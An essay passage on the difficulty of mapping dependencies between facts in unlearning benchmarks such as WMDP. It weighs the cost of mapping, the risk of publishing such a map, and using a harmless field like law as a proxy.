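WMDP cost more than $200,000 to develop, or over $50 per question, and it doesn't record any dependencies. Mapping them would take far more work if experts had to check every combination, since 1,000 facts form about 500,000 pairs and 166 million groups of three. Working backward from a few targets would take much less effort, as would letting a language model propose the witnesses for experts to check. But either shortcut could miss a witness, and the benchmark would then give a good score to a removal that doesn't work.

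When a benchmark uses invented facts, as EDU-RELAT does, its makers write the rules that connect them, so the map of those connections is complete. But facts about invented families may be much easier to disentangle than facts about real biology.

Publishing the map of witnesses is a more serious problem, because it would show which facts together are enough to reach a hazardous conclusion. A list of separate questions reveals little about how to combine the answers. For WMDP, Li and colleagues excluded every question that an expert flagged as sensitive, had two more experts check each biology and chemistry question, and sought legal advice on export controls. Reviewers using a similar process could reject the map even if they approved every fact in it.

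Releasing only the harmless half would not fully solve this. Its questions would be chosen because they share premises with the hazard, so a careful reader could work out some of those premises.

A trusted organization could keep the map private and report only scores, much as Li and colleagues did with their 122 withheld questions. But then outside researchers could not check the map for errors or use it to develop better methods. Li and colleagues created a public benchmark because private tests were limiting this research.

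A harmless subject with a similar structure may be enough for developing unlearning methods. Researchers could map part of law, remove one area, count the conclusions lost in jurisprudence, and publish everything. They would learn which methods avoid unnecessary damage, but a developer would still need a private test to find out what a particular model had lost in a hazardous field.
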